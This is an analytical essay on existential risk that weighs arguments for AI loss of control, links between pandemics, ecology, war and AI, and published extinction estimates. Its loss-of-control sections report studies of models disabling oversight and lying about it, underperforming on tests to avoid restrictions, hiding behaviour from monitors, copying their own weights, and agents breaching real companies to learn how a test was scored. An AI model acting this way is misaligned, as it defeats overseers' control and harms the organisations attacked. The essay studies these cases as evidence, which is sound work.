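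The more convincing part of the argument is that seemingly minor harms can weaken the response to something worse. People who trust nothing they read are harder to evacuate or vaccinate. If so, it is a mistake to treat propaganda, surveillance and job losses separately from existential risk. To prevent a decisive catastrophe, governments would have to control a handful of leading developers, but to prevent an accumulative one they would have to watch many sectors at once, as financial regulators do when they look for trouble spreading between banks. Nobody has measured how much of this damage a society can absorb, and Kasirzadeh calls for simulations to find out.

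### The argument for loss of control

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the best-known version of the decisive argument as six claims about the years up to 2070. In a shorter form, it has four premises:

1. AI systems become capable enough to defeat human efforts to control them.
2. Some of these systems pursue goals that people did not intend.
3. Those systems gain power over people and keep it.
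4. People cannot recover.

A "goal" here only means an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards, so the argument doesn't require a machine to be conscious or to hate anyone. The argument depends on all four premises, so someone who gave each an even chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the probability of the conclusion at 1 in 16.

### Will AI systems become capable enough?

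To escape control, an AI system would need to plan over long periods, hide its actions, and keep running when people tried to stop it. Experts disagree about which abilities it would need and how strong they must be. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents could not yet work alone for long enough to escape control. Agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier, but they failed at longer ones and lost track of their progress.

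Measurements since then make this less reassuring. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives people and AI models the same tasks and estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long it takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023. By May 2026, METR had measured at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Bengio and colleagues cite a doubling in task length about every seven months since 2019, but METR's January figures imply a doubling about every three months since 2024.

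These are mostly software tasks with clear answers, and a 50% success rate is too low to rely on for a plan that has to work the first time. Still, arguments that assume AI agents can't work alone for more than an hour are already out of date.

A more durable objection is that a capable AI system does not necessarily have power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform the world. New methods have to become products, and then people and institutions have to change how they work. In slides on the essay, Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and products. A high test score does not show that anyone can use a system for real work. *AI as Normal Technology* also describes superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Narayanan and Kapoor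 focus instead on how far a system can change the world around it, and people decide much of that when they choose what to connect it to.

Critics reply that AI is already spreading unusually fast. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and Americans have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the writer Scott Alexander argues that professionals use chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to approve. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, repeats many of his points with another year of evidence. It also says the essay it criticizes is popular mainly because people want it to be true, though even if that is so, it does not make the essay wrong.

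Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest on the economy, where slow adoption delays AI's effects. It is weaker on loss of control, because that could begin inside an AI company. A company's newest model may have access to powerful computers and the company's own code months before any hospital or bank decides whether to buy it.

### Will they pursue goals that people did not intend?

Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding some behaviour, rather than writing their goals line by line, and this can go wrong in two ways. First, the reward may not match what the developers wanted. In one simulated garden, a system rewarded for seeing few dry tomato plants learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw none. Second, the system may learn the wrong goal from a good reward. Researchers trained another system to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin,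 the system ignored it and went to the old spot.

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that mistakes like these will happen but doubts that they lead to disaster. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he observes that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would endanger nobody. A catastrophe requires a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or so much weight to something else that nothing could outweigh it. Many of the standard examples involve very simple systems, whereas language models have learned from a large part of human writing and understand what people mean.

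Thorstad tested a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to run more trials. He gave GPT-4o, by then far from the best model, the same goal and asked whether it would do this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This shows that the model understood the problem, but a model's answers in conversation are weak evidence of what it will do in the middle of a long task where it is rewarded for results. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which language models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Other models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. When developers penalised such behaviour in training, some models learned to hide it from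 the monitors instead of stopping.

The experimenters often set up the conflict on purpose, and an instruction to succeed at all costs is likely to cause trouble. The results are still evidence against the view that only primitive systems pursue the wrong thing. They do not show a system that places no value on human survival, so the second premise, in the form the argument requires, still depends mostly on reasoning.

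### Would they seek power, and could they keep it?

The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is instrumental convergence. Money and computing power are useful for almost any goal, and a system that has been switched off can no longer pursue its goal, whether that is curing cancer or writing poetry. Systems with very different goals might therefore all try to acquire these resources and avoid being switched off.

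Thorstad separates three claims that are easily confused: that power would help an agent achieve many different goals, that many agents would therefore pursue power, and that they would pursue it so far as to disempower humanity permanently. The first is hard to deny, but the argument depends on the third. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

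Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the argument in 2021. They proved that, in a certain sense, keeping options open is the best choice under most possible goals. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down or settle in one of nine other states, and each of the ten states gets a different value at random. Shutdown will have the highest value only one time in ten, so an agent that cares mainly about where it ends up will avoid shutdown the other nine times.

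Thorstad makes three objections. The first is that avoiding shutdown is a long way from taking over the world. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that their agents would also gather resources at the expense of others.

His next objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown state with a hundred harmless ones, such as counting different flocks of sheep. The agent can move between these states but can never leave Dreamland. The best of the 109 states is now in Dreamland about 92% of the time, so by the same reasoning most agents would go there and stay. If so, engineers have an easy way to make dangerous systems harmless. But if any intelligent agent would see that counting sheep forever is much like being switched off, and so avoid Dreamland, then counting states is not a good guide to behaviour.

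Finally, an AI system that learns from human examples is more likely to end up with some sets of values than others. The same is true of people. Thorstad assigns a value of 1 to helping an old woman across the street and −100 to robbing her. A person with those two values swapped is possible, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person.

These are good objections to the theorem as a prediction about real systems, but they do not show that AI is safe. Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail to prove their conclusion. He also holds that those arguments must establish that a wide range of agents would seek catastrophic power, although AI could be dangerous even if few would. Developers run many copies of the same model, so one model with the wrong goals might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

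A system that sought power would still have to get it from people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think competition could make this easier, because a race between the United States and China would push developers to cut corners on safety. They add that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that carelessness can also ruin a company. The self-driving car firm Cruise lost its Californian permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner later closed the robotaxi business. Unlike a car crash on a public road, though, a failure inside an AI laboratory may never become known to outsiders.

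People could often switch an AI system off, which would make it even harder for the system to keep power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls shutdown a practical safeguard for a model running on known machines, but also examines where it fails. Copies may be running elsewhere. Hospitals or banks may depend on the system, so switching it off would also do harm. People may notice the danger too late, after others have acted on the system's output. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a wider set of ordinary controls, including audits, monitoring and strict limits on what each system may do.

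Nobody has shown that a current model could keep running for long outside its developer's control. In one laboratory study, researchers told a model that certain files were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and it copied them to a new server. But Bengio and colleagues reported in February that models could not reliably complete other necessary steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computers.

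### Could people recover?

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible, and only the latter are permanent. Shutting down most of the world's data centres for a month would be extremely costly, but societies managed without AI until very recently and could probably do so again.

This is currently a strong objection to the fourth premise. AI systems run on electricity from power stations that people operate and on chips from factories that people maintain, so an AI that turned against its makers would still depend on people for spare parts. It might pay or deceive some people into helping, but it would be vulnerable for as long as it needed them. The objection will weaken if robots take over this work, or if people forget how to manage without the systems they rely on. Sienicki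 and Sienicki suggest judging delegation by whether people could reverse it in practice, whatever the law allows. Keeping trained staff and backup systems costs money every year, so some companies will probably stop doing it.

Even if humanity permanently lost power to AI, the result might not be a catastrophe. The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes several kinds of disempowerment and argues that many would be far less serious than that. People already have little say over most of what shapes their lives, and some might accept a wise and generous machine government. By Bostrom's definition, losing power would be a catastrophe if it meant that humanity lost most of what it could have become. People will disagree about whether it would mean that, even if they agree on all the facts.

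### What extinction would further require

Sienicki and Sienicki list three permanent outcomes: extinction, unrecoverable collapse, and the disempowerment of people who are still alive. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Losing control of AI would not by itself kill anyone, and a cyberattack that wrecked the world economy would leave billions of people alive.

They express part of this as a formula. Let *C* be a global catastrophe caused by AI, and let *Q* be the chance that humanity would come through such a catastrophe without any of the three permanent outcomes. Then

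P(permanent outcome) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(permanent outcome without *C*)

If, for illustration, *C* had a probability of 10% and *Q* were 95%, the first term would be 0.5%. The second term covers cases such as a slow transfer of decisions to machines without any dramatic event. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers, and their formula only separates the questions. But it shows that someone who expects a terrible AI disaster still needs a further reason to expect extinction.

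To cause extinction, an AI would have to kill even the scattered groups that would probably survive a natural pandemic, a nuclear winter or extreme heat. Unlike those hazards, an AI that treated survivors as a threat might keep searching for them, or try one method after another. It could also kill people without targeting them, by using so much land, water or energy for its own purposes that nobody could grow food.

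Either way, the system would have to keep running without human help. If it killed the people who run the power stations before it had machines to replace them, it would soon stop working. An AI that planned ahead would therefore have a reason to keep people alive at first, which might give them time to notice and respond. Extinction therefore requires robots and automated factories on a scale that nobody has built, in addition to all four premises being true. Permanent disempowerment requires much less, since people could gradually hand over control of a working economy while remaining healthy and well fed.

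### When laboratories' own agents broke into real systems

Until the summer of 2026, most of the evidence for unintended goals in AI systems came from simulations. That July, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI agents gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

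Anthropic, another leading developer, looked for similar cases and disclosed that month that its models had breached three real organisations since April during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

These incidents are much better evidence for the second premise than any laboratory experiment, because capable language models took harmful actions against real companies without their developers intending it. The July attack also looks like a small case of instrumental behaviour, because the agents broke into a computer system as a means to something else. It also shows how slow detection can be. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face made it public on the 16th, and OpenAI worked out on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible.

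These incidents are weak evidence for the third and fourth premises. The developers had set the agents to hacking, so the failure was partly one of keeping them to the right target. METR's account of the agents' aim does not suggest that they were trying to gain lasting power, and OpenAI contained them once it knew. AP reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September after further incidents, so the people in charge could still stop training. Breaking into a company is also far easier than holding out against governments that control the electricity supply. The incidents give mixed support to Narayanan and Kapoor's faith in ordinary safeguards, because the isolation failed but people found the problem and fixed the damage before it spread further.

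### Why the evidence is hard to read

Tests are becoming less reliable evidence that an AI model is safe. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, and that some behave differently as a result. A model may therefore do well because it is safe or because it has recognised the test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends tracking the abilities that a loss of control would require, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself or resist shutdown, to give researchers early warning. This helps only if models show their full abilities in tests.

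Past events are not much of a guide either. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, compare AI with medicine. Doctors worried about a new drug know what liver damage looks like and can count the cases. With AI, nobody can list everything that might go wrong, so a probability based on past accidents leaves out whatever has not happened yet. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios of possible disasters and that insurers separately estimate how likely and costly each would be. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024, the US government asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

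## How do the threats make one another worse?

Toby Ord uses the term "risk factor" for a condition that threatens humanity mainly by making other catastrophes more likely or harder to survive. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) gives war between great powers as the usual example. Even if most people survived the war, it could push governments to use nuclear weapons or to develop new weapons that they would not have paid for in peacetime. Ecological decline, pandemics and AI can all be risk factors as well as hazards, but the evidence is much better for some links between them than for others.

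### How new diseases reach people

Most new human diseases come from animals. Spillover, the passage of a pathogen from an animal to a person, can become more likely when people clear land, trade wild animals or warm the climate.

Some of the clearest evidence on how land clearing affects disease comes from Australia, where fruit bats pass the Hendra virus to horses, which pass it to people. Peggy Eby and colleagues studied 25 years of records and reported in 2022 that as people cleared the forests whose winter blossom had fed the bats, the bats settled in towns and farmland, and clusters of horses caught the virus after food shortages. When the remaining forests flowered well in winter, the bats returned to them and the infections in horses stopped. This suggests that replanting trees that flower in winter could help prevent infections.

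In *The anthropogenic fingerprint on emerging infectious diseases*, Gibb, Ryan and colleagues (2026) used 58,319 outbreak records for 32 diseases to compare outbreak sites with other inhabited places on 16 possible influences, such as forest loss, livestock and warming. The risk was typically highest where people and livestock live among patches of forest. But the effects of deforestation, warming and intensive farming varied widely from one disease to another, and diseases that spread directly from animals to people, such as Ebola and mpox, had few causes in common.

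Access to health care was the most consistent influence on the outbreak records. The number of reported outbreaks fell by a median of 32% for each extra hour of travel to a clinic, so a map of known outbreaks partly reflects where the clinics are. Differences in detection also affect trends over time. *Pathogens and planetary change* (2025) describes a steep rise in recorded spillovers during the twentieth century but notes that better detection may explain part of it.

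The evidence on wildlife trade is more consistent. *Wildlife trade drives animal-to-human pathogen transmission over 40 years* (Gippet, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 41% of the 2,079 mammal species in trade share at least one pathogen with people, compared with 6.4% of other mammals. Much of this gap has other explanations, such as that scientists study traded species more. After adjusting for these, traded mammals were still 1.5 times as likely to share a pathogen with people, and selling animals alive raised the likelihood further.

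Gippet and colleagues also estimated that, on average, a species shares one more pathogen with people for every ten years it has been traded. This association comes from comparing species with long and short trading histories rather than following infections in each species over time. Some of the shared pathogens will also have passed from people to animals. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if repeated contact gives pathogens more chances to cross between species.

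Biologists disagree more about whether the loss of species increases disease. Where many kinds of animals live together, ticks often bite animals that do not pass on Lyme disease. If the other animals disappear and mice remain, more ticks feed on mice, which pass it on readily. However, a place with more species may also start with more kinds of pathogens. *Mechanisms underlying the impact of environmental factors* (2026) concludes that the relationship between biodiversity and disease is not universal.

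Warming can cause spillover by making animals move. *Modeling climate-driven changes in potential zoonotic virus density across Australia* (2026) explains that species looking for a suitable climate may meet others for the first time and exchange pathogens with them. Colin Carlson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that such meetings would cause about 4,000 new viral transmissions between mammal species by 2070. Most of these would be between wild animals, and only some of the viruses could infect people. *Assessing the risk of diseases with epidemic and pandemic potential* (2025) found that the diseases that most worry the WHO had a higher risk of outbreaks with higher temperatures, more rain and water shortages.

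All of this concerns how outbreaks start. Gibb and colleagues deliberately left out what turns an outbreak into a pandemic. Ecological damage could double the number of outbreaks without making any of them deadlier, although each additional one would be another chance for a dangerous pathogen to spread.

### From hunger and thirst to war

In 1815 the Indonesian volcano Tambora erupted and cooled the world by about 1 °C. According to Noy and Uher, crops failed on several continents, food prices rose, and famine and epidemics followed in Europe, the United States and China. The political effects are much less clear. Some historians think the crisis helped create the first welfare policies, while others think it moved politics to the right. Noy and Uher conclude that the eruption contributed to social change but was not its main cause.

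Modern data also suggest that politics largely determines whether hunger leads to violence. Nina von Uexkull and colleagues studied droughts and civil conflicts in Asia and Africa between 1989 and 2014. For most groups, a growing-season drought made little difference, but it made continued fighting more likely among groups that depended on farming and among politically excluded groups in very poor countries.

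Countries that share rivers cooperate more often than they fight. Aaron Wolf and colleagues examined 1,831 dealings between governments over shared water from 1948 to 1999. Two-thirds were cooperative and only 37 involved violence, 30 of them between Israel and its neighbours. That pattern may not hold in a hotter century with more people, and some of the states that share rivers have nuclear weapons. In April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India suspended the treaty that divides the Indus rivers between it and Pakistan. Pakistan said it would treat any diversion of its water as an act of war, and the two countries exchanged air and missile strikes for four days in May. The water dispute did not start that fighting, but it gives the two countries another reason to fight.

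The evidence that war causes hunger is much stronger than the evidence that food shortages cause war. Russia and Ukraine supplied more than a quarter of the world's wheat exports before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and world food prices reached a record the following month. A war that began over food could therefore make the shortage worse.

### What a pandemic uses up

A pandemic takes staff, money and attention away from work on other dangers. The WHO estimated that malaria killed 69,000 more people in 2020 than in 2019, and attributed about two-thirds of the increase to disrupted health services. In 2021, about 25 million children missed routine vaccinations, the most in over a decade. Governments also postponed the UN climate conference by a year and the review of the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons by more than two years.

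The cost of a pandemic can also limit what governments can spend on the next crisis. McLaughlin and Beck cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. About half of that is lost output, which would have produced tax revenue. The rest is a monetary value placed on deaths and ill health, which the government could not have spent on something else.

A country can sometimes cope with two crises at once. When Cyclone Amphan approached Bangladesh in May 2020, Covid-19 made it unsafe to crowd people into the usual shelters. The government roughly tripled the number of shelters by using schools and other buildings, and moved more than 2 million people. But Bangladesh had decades of practice with cyclones, and the virus had not yet spread widely there.

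### AI as a risk factor

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI could raise existential risk without ever escaping human control, and even without becoming more capable than it was in 2022. Their main concern is AI's effect on power. Besides weakening safety, an AI arms race between the United States and China could lead them to cooperate less and invest in autonomous weapons. Large technology companies can also resist government attempts to regulate them. In 2021, when Australia planned to make Facebook pay for news, the company restricted Australian news on its site until the two sides reached an agreement. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen show that such paths are possible but do not estimate how likely they are.

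AI could make war more likely if it gave leaders bad advice or left them less time to think. Early in 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had top language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly every game. No real cities were at risk in the games, and no government is known to let a language model decide on war, so the result is weak evidence of how likely a real war is. It is still a good reason not to rely on such a model for advice in a crisis. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

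Disinformation could add to this danger, even without AI. In 2016 a fake news story about an Israeli nuclear threat led Pakistan's defence minister to remind Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. AI makes such stories cheaper to produce and possibly more convincing. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

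So far, AI-made content seems to have affected politics less than many people feared. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found only 27 pieces of it that spread widely during the British, French and European elections of 2024, and no sign that they changed a result. Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. In experiments by Thomas Costello and colleagues, a short conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% for at least two months.

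Of the links between these threats, the one between AI and engineered disease has been tested most directly. In these tests, AI gave beginners little or no measurable help with laboratory work but considerable help with planning.

### AI as a remedy, and the electricity it uses

The same abilities could help against several of these threats. Vaccine designers need to know the shape of the protein they are targeting, and finding it used to take years of laboratory work. Researchers at Oxford University used AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, to help them understand a malaria protein they had long struggled with.

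Design is rarely the slowest step in producing a vaccine. Moderna chose the design for its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genome, but then needed most of a year for trials and manufacture. AI would probably help most against an unfamiliar pathogen, when nobody yet knows which part of it a vaccine should target.

AI already helps with weather forecasting on a large scale. In 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its GenCast model had beaten the leading European forecasting system on 97% of the measures tested, for forecasts of up to 15 days. The following year, the Indian government sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers, who can lose a crop by sowing too early. Better forecasts can reduce food losses and some of the political pressure that results from them, though they do not prevent droughts.

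AI could also help to run power grids, find faults and save energy in factories and buildings, but it uses a lot of electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, estimates that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than the year before. That is under 2% of the world's electricity, and AI accounts for only part of it. The agency expects data centres' electricity use to roughly double by 2030. The demand is concentrated in a few places, such as Ireland, where data centres use more than a fifth of the country's electricity.

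In 2025 the IEA put emissions from this electricity at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, rising to 300 million by 2035, or 500 million if AI grows very fast. It also estimated that existing uses of AI could cut energy-related emissions by about 5% in 2035 if they became widespread. That cut would be well over a billion tonnes, several times the projected emissions from the electricity.

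But unlike the emissions, the savings are uncertain. The agency saw no momentum towards such wide use, and cheaper energy services can lead people to use more of them. Oil companies also use AI to find and extract oil. For now, AI's electricity use adds modestly to climate change, and most of AI's potential climate benefits have not been realised.

### One system or a list of hazards?

Some researchers think these links matter so much that it is a mistake to study the threats separately. They often use the word "polycrisis" for several crises that worsen one another. Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Global polycrisis*, describe how a slow stress weakens a system until a sudden event pushes it into crisis, much as a dry summer prepares a forest for a spark. They identify three ways in which crises in different systems can become connected:

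- *Common stresses* weaken several systems at once. A drought can reduce both harvests and hydroelectric power.
- *Domino effects* carry a crisis from one system to the next, as when the invasion of Ukraine raised food and fuel prices far from the fighting.
- *Feedbacks* run in both directions. Economic trouble can bring nationalists to power, who cooperate less with other countries, which causes more economic trouble.

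The term "polycrisis" has critics. The historian Niall Ferguson dismissed it as "just history happening" when it became fashionable at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2023. Others complained that it hides the people and companies who profit from the damage. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *New study ahead of Davos* (2026) reports on interviews with 50 research experts, who understood the term in four different ways but agreed that it was more than a buzzword. Their agreement is weak evidence that the concept is useful, since people who work on a subject seldom think it empty. Predictions that the study of single hazards would miss would be better evidence, but there are few so far.

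A more substantial criticism of hazard-by-hazard lists is that they name asteroids, viruses and weapons but leave out the condition of the society they strike. Systemic-risk researchers argue that modern societies have become more vulnerable to the largest shocks because they are more connected, rely on fewer crops and suppliers, and depend on technology that no single person understands. Alexander Siegenfeld and Yaneer Bar-Yam compare this to tying together a hundred ladders that lean against a wall, which makes each ladder less likely to fall but means that if one falls, they all do.

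Famine deaths have fallen greatly since the 1960s while trade has grown, which fits the comparison. But this is evidence only about small and medium shocks.

Lists of threats can also miss dangers that lie dormant until something else goes wrong, which Luke Kemp calls latent risk. If governments cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, and a war or pandemic then grounded the aircraft for years, decades of suppressed warming could arrive within a few years, just when people were least able to cope. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine reply that several countries could keep spare aircraft ready, and that they would have months to restart spraying. Separate entries for climate change and pandemics would miss this combined danger, though it could be worse than either alone.

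The case for listing the threats separately is practical. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, a handful of companies lead in AI, and 78 fossil fuel producers account for more than 70% of industrial carbon dioxide emissions since the nineteenth century. A list can show who could reduce each danger and what they could measure, such as warheads or tonnes of carbon dioxide. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to phase out particular chemicals and could check whether factories had stopped making them. If officials treated every problem as part of one crisis, each could blame a failure on someone else's part of it.

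People who write about global risk often examine the dangers both separately and together. The Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 risk report goes through them one at a time, but its closing chapter, *Conclusion*, by Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape, describes them as "accelerating and reinforcing one another". McLaughlin and Beck want to include the planetary boundaries in the wider list of global catastrophic risks, because the researchers who study the two rarely engage with each other's work. They link pandemics to the biodiversity boundary unless someone engineered the pathogen, which makes COVID-19 hard to classify, since its origin is disputed.

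### Dividing a risk between two causes

Suppose engineered pandemics would carry a 1% risk of catastrophe this century without AI and a 3% risk with it. An analyst could count the extra two percentage points as either pandemic risk or AI risk.

| Method | Entered under pathogens | Entered under AI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the hazard that does the killing | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| By what AI adds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
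| By what removing each cause would prevent | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The first two methods are both consistent, although AI looks harmless in one and twice as dangerous as pathogens in the other. The third counts the two additional points twice, so its sum is larger than the whole risk. Each figure in that row is still correct by itself, because removing engineered pathogens would avoid all three points and removing AI would avoid two. Adding the figures together is a mistake, and an easy one to make when different teams study AI and biology.

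The problem is sharper when a disaster needs two conditions. Imagine a famine that kills 10 million people only if harvests fail and exporting countries also close their borders. If harvests have a 10% chance of failing in a given decade, and exporters then have a 50% chance of closing their borders, the expected toll is

0.1 × 0.5 × 10 million = 500,000 deaths

Preventing the crop failure would prevent all 500,000 deaths, and so would keeping the borders open. Each condition is therefore responsible for 100% of the deaths, and the shares add up to 200%, but preventing both would still save only 500,000 people.

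The same puzzle arises with phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that damages the brain only if a child eats ordinary amounts of a common component of protein. Changing either the gene or the diet would prevent all the damage, so each cause's share is 100% and the shares add up to 200%. The shares can also add up to less than the whole. If drought and locusts would each have destroyed a harvest completely, removing only one of them would have saved nothing, so the shares add up to zero.

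The Shapley value, a method from economics, makes the shares add up. It takes the causes in every possible order and averages what each one adds. In the pandemic example, pathogens add one point if they come first and three if they come after AI, for an average of two. AI adds nothing if it comes first, because there are no pathogens for it to help with, and two points if it comes second, for an average of one. The two shares add up to the full three points.

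In the famine example, the method assigns half of the deaths to each condition. This would mislead a government that could afford to deal with only one of them. By this method, dealing with one condition would appear to save 250,000 people, when it would actually save all 500,000.

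## How likely is each threat to cause extinction, and can the estimates be trusted?

Three well-known sets of estimates cover several threats: a survey at an Oxford conference in 2008, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* in 2020, and a forecasting tournament in 2022. Their estimates of the overall risk over the next hundred years or so range from 1% to 19%.

### The main estimates

For *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), people attending a conference on the subject gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median answer for human extinction from all causes was 19%. Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to treat the results with caution, partly because they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

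AI and weapons made by molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, had the highest medians in that survey, at 5% each. Twelve years later Ord put nanotechnology in a group of "other" human-made risks, together with permanent tyranny and hostile aliens, and gave the whole group 1 in 50. Lists like these partly reflect what people were worried about when they were made.

Ord's figures are one person's judgement of the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years. He put the total at 1 in 6, with AI accounting for more than half. He said each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, a margin that *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* finds surprisingly narrow. The essay also points out that Ord never says exactly what his 1 in 10 for "unaligned" AI covers. It might cover only an AI that seizes power, or it might also include a slow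 handover of decisions to machines and deliberate misuse. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) notes that the figure already assumes people will work hard to make AI safe, so it would be higher without that work.

In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

| | Oxford survey, 2008 | Ord, 2020 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Experts on each subject, 2022 | Can the figures be compared? |
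|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Extinction | Extinction, or permanent collapse or tyranny | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Ord's outcome is broader |
| Horizon | By 2100 | Within 100 years | By 2100 | By 2100 | Roughly |
| AI | 5% | 10% | 0.38% | 3% | Not with Ord, who may count a takeover that leaves people alive |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% | Roughly, but very few experts answered in 2022 |
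| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% | Roughly |
| Natural pandemic | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.0018% | – | Roughly |
| Climate change | – | 0.1% | – | – | No, only Ord gives a figure |
| Other environmental damage | – | 0.1% | – | – | No, only Ord gives a figure |
| All causes | 19% | 17% | 1% | 6% | No, each total covers a different set of dangers |

Ord counts some catastrophes that people survive as well as extinction, which should make his figures higher than the superforecasters', but this explains only some of the differences. His figure for AI is 26 times theirs, and some of that gap could come from futures in which AI takes power and lets people live. His figure for engineered pandemics is about 330 times theirs, but the two figures for nuclear war are nearly the same. A plague doesn't seem much more likely than a nuclear war to leave survivors who never rebuild, so Ord and the superforecasters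 probably just disagree about how dangerous engineered pathogens are.

The empty cells in the table matter because neither the 2008 survey nor the tournament produced an extinction estimate for climate change. The survey had no question about it, although several respondents wrote it in as a risk they thought important. The tournament had questions about temperatures and clean technology, but its extinction estimates cover only AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural hazards such as asteroids. The claim that researchers rate AI or engineered pathogens as more likely than climate change to end humanity therefore usually rests on Ord's numbers. There are good physical reasons to doubt that warming could kill everyone, but they don't provide a second estimate of the probability.

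Ord has since changed his mind about some of the risks without publishing new numbers. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he judged that the existential risk from climate change had fallen, because the highest emission scenarios now look unlikely and scientists have narrowed the range of warming that a given amount of carbon would cause. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine, the prospect of a new arms race, and the withdrawal of a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace. He had rated the two risks equal in 2020, so he now ranks nuclear war higher.

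### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and most of the others were experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons or general existential risk. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams for another round of argument and revision. Finally, each merged team saw other teams' forecasts and arguments and could revise once more. According to Clancy, participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

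The institute offered money for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, and for written arguments that helped other people forecast better. It could not sensibly pay for accuracy about 2100, so for distant dates it used reciprocal scoring. Participants predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and earned more the closer they came.

The people who best predicted others' forecasts were less worried than the rest. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the top fifth of superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.088% to AI causing extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts (only five people) gave 0.24%. But reciprocal scoring measures how well someone knows other people's opinions, so if most of those opinions are wrong, it rewards people for accurately predicting wrong answers. Superforecasters also scored higher only because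 they were better at predicting one another, which is unsurprising in a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even though there was money on offer for persuading them. The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. The teams' notes show that one argument was over whether an AI would bother to kill the last scattered groups of people, such as the two million who live in the Sahara. The more worried participants answered that a very capable AI might invent methods nobody has thought of, and that only one attempt would have to succeed.

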